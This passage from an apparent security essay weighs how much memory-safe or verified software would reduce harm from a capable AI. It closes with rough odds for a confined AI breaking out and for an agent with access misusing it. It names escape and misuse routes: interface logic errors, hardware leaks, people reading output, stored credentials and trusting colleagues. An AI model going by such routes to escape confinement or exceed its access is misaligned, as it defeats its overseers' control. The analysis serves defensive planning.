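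The owners of many of these systems could have installed a fix, which is far less work than moving to new software. Yet in Verizon's data, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue. AI has made it much easier to rewrite a program in Rust, but hospitals and other organisations still have to install the new version. There is little reason to expect them to replace a working firewall or database sooner than they would patch it.

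Attackers also seem to move when one target gets harder. Charrier and colleagues report that browsers accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025, well below their share in 2021 and 2022, and take this as a sign that browser defences are working. But the yearly total stayed between 60 and 100, while operating systems and business products made up a larger share. Part of the fall may be due to attackers hiding browser exploits better, but if the rest is real, stronger browsers did more to redirect attackers than to reduce how often they succeeded.

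### Whether attackers simply go round the proof

In online forums about AI risk, some people with long experience in security object more broadly that attackers bypass whatever has been verified, through an old system, a bad setting or a careless person. They argue that skilled human testers with enough time already reach their goal in almost any large organisation, and that a capable AI would work faster than staff could respond, so defences that only delay an attacker would help very little. On this view, converting only some systems achieves almost nothing, and society would have to secure nearly everything before such an AI appeared, which could take decades.

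The usual reply is that some systems matter far more than others, and owners can convert those first. These include the computers that store and run AI models, the hardware that could limit how much computing an AI gets, and power grid controls.

The objection holds for an AI that can use any victim, but many targets are not interchangeable. An AI that wants to steal a particular company's model weights has to reach a machine that holds them, and breaking into poorly protected systems elsewhere won't help unless one of them offers a way in. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of systems account for half of all possible harm, and that conversion makes a successful attack on any system 40% less likely. Converting that 1% would cut the expected harm by 20%, compared with 0.4% for converting 1% of systems at random.

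For this to work, the owner has to put whatever controls the critical system behind the same boundary. A verified server is little use if an engineer's ordinary laptop holds a login that can shut it down. In 2025, Mandiant saw ransomware groups target such systems, including the software that manages virtual machines and the backups a victim would need to recover. It recommends the strictest access limits for management software, and backups that nobody can alter and that don't depend on the company's main account system. DARPA's partly verified helicopter suggests that an owner doesn't have to convert everything behind that boundary.

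The forum argument's deadline has also partly passed. Models that can find unknown flaws in every major operating system already exist, so it is too late to secure everything before they arrive. Which systems are converted first therefore matters more.

### What to do next in each situation

In the confined system example, logic errors are the largest remaining route after memory safety. Giving the AI a simpler interface, if that cut this route's chance from 0.2 to 0.05, would lower the total from 0.29 to 0.15. Using a dedicated machine to remove the hardware route would lower the total only to 0.25, but may be easier to arrange.

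No single repair constrains the agent much. Cutting the credentials route from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the total from 0.86 to 0.75, and lowering it to 0.31 requires defenders to cut the logic-error and people routes to 0.1 as well. Controlling a step that all the routes share is more efficient. If every harmful plan ends with the agent sending data outside the company or deleting something, a control that stops half of those final actions would halve the total to 0.43, whichever route the agent took.

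The percentages in the table are rough estimates from the calculations above.

| Situation | What the defences remove | What remains | Next most useful measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confined system | Most memory errors in the sandbox and kernel; about 40% to 75% of the chance of a breakout | Logic errors in the interface, hardware leaks and faults, people who read the output | A simpler interface with short, fixed-format messages, then a dedicated machine |
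| Agent with access | One route among several; about 2% to 25% of the chance of success | Permissions the agent already holds, stored credentials, logic errors, colleagues who trust it | Narrow permissions, with separate approval for actions that are hard to undo |
| Outside attacker | About 2% of intrusions at the first step today, and at most about 11% with full conversion | Old systems, injection and missing checks, stolen credentials, deceived staff | Fast, automatic updates for exposed systems and hardware keys for staff, with critical systems converted first |
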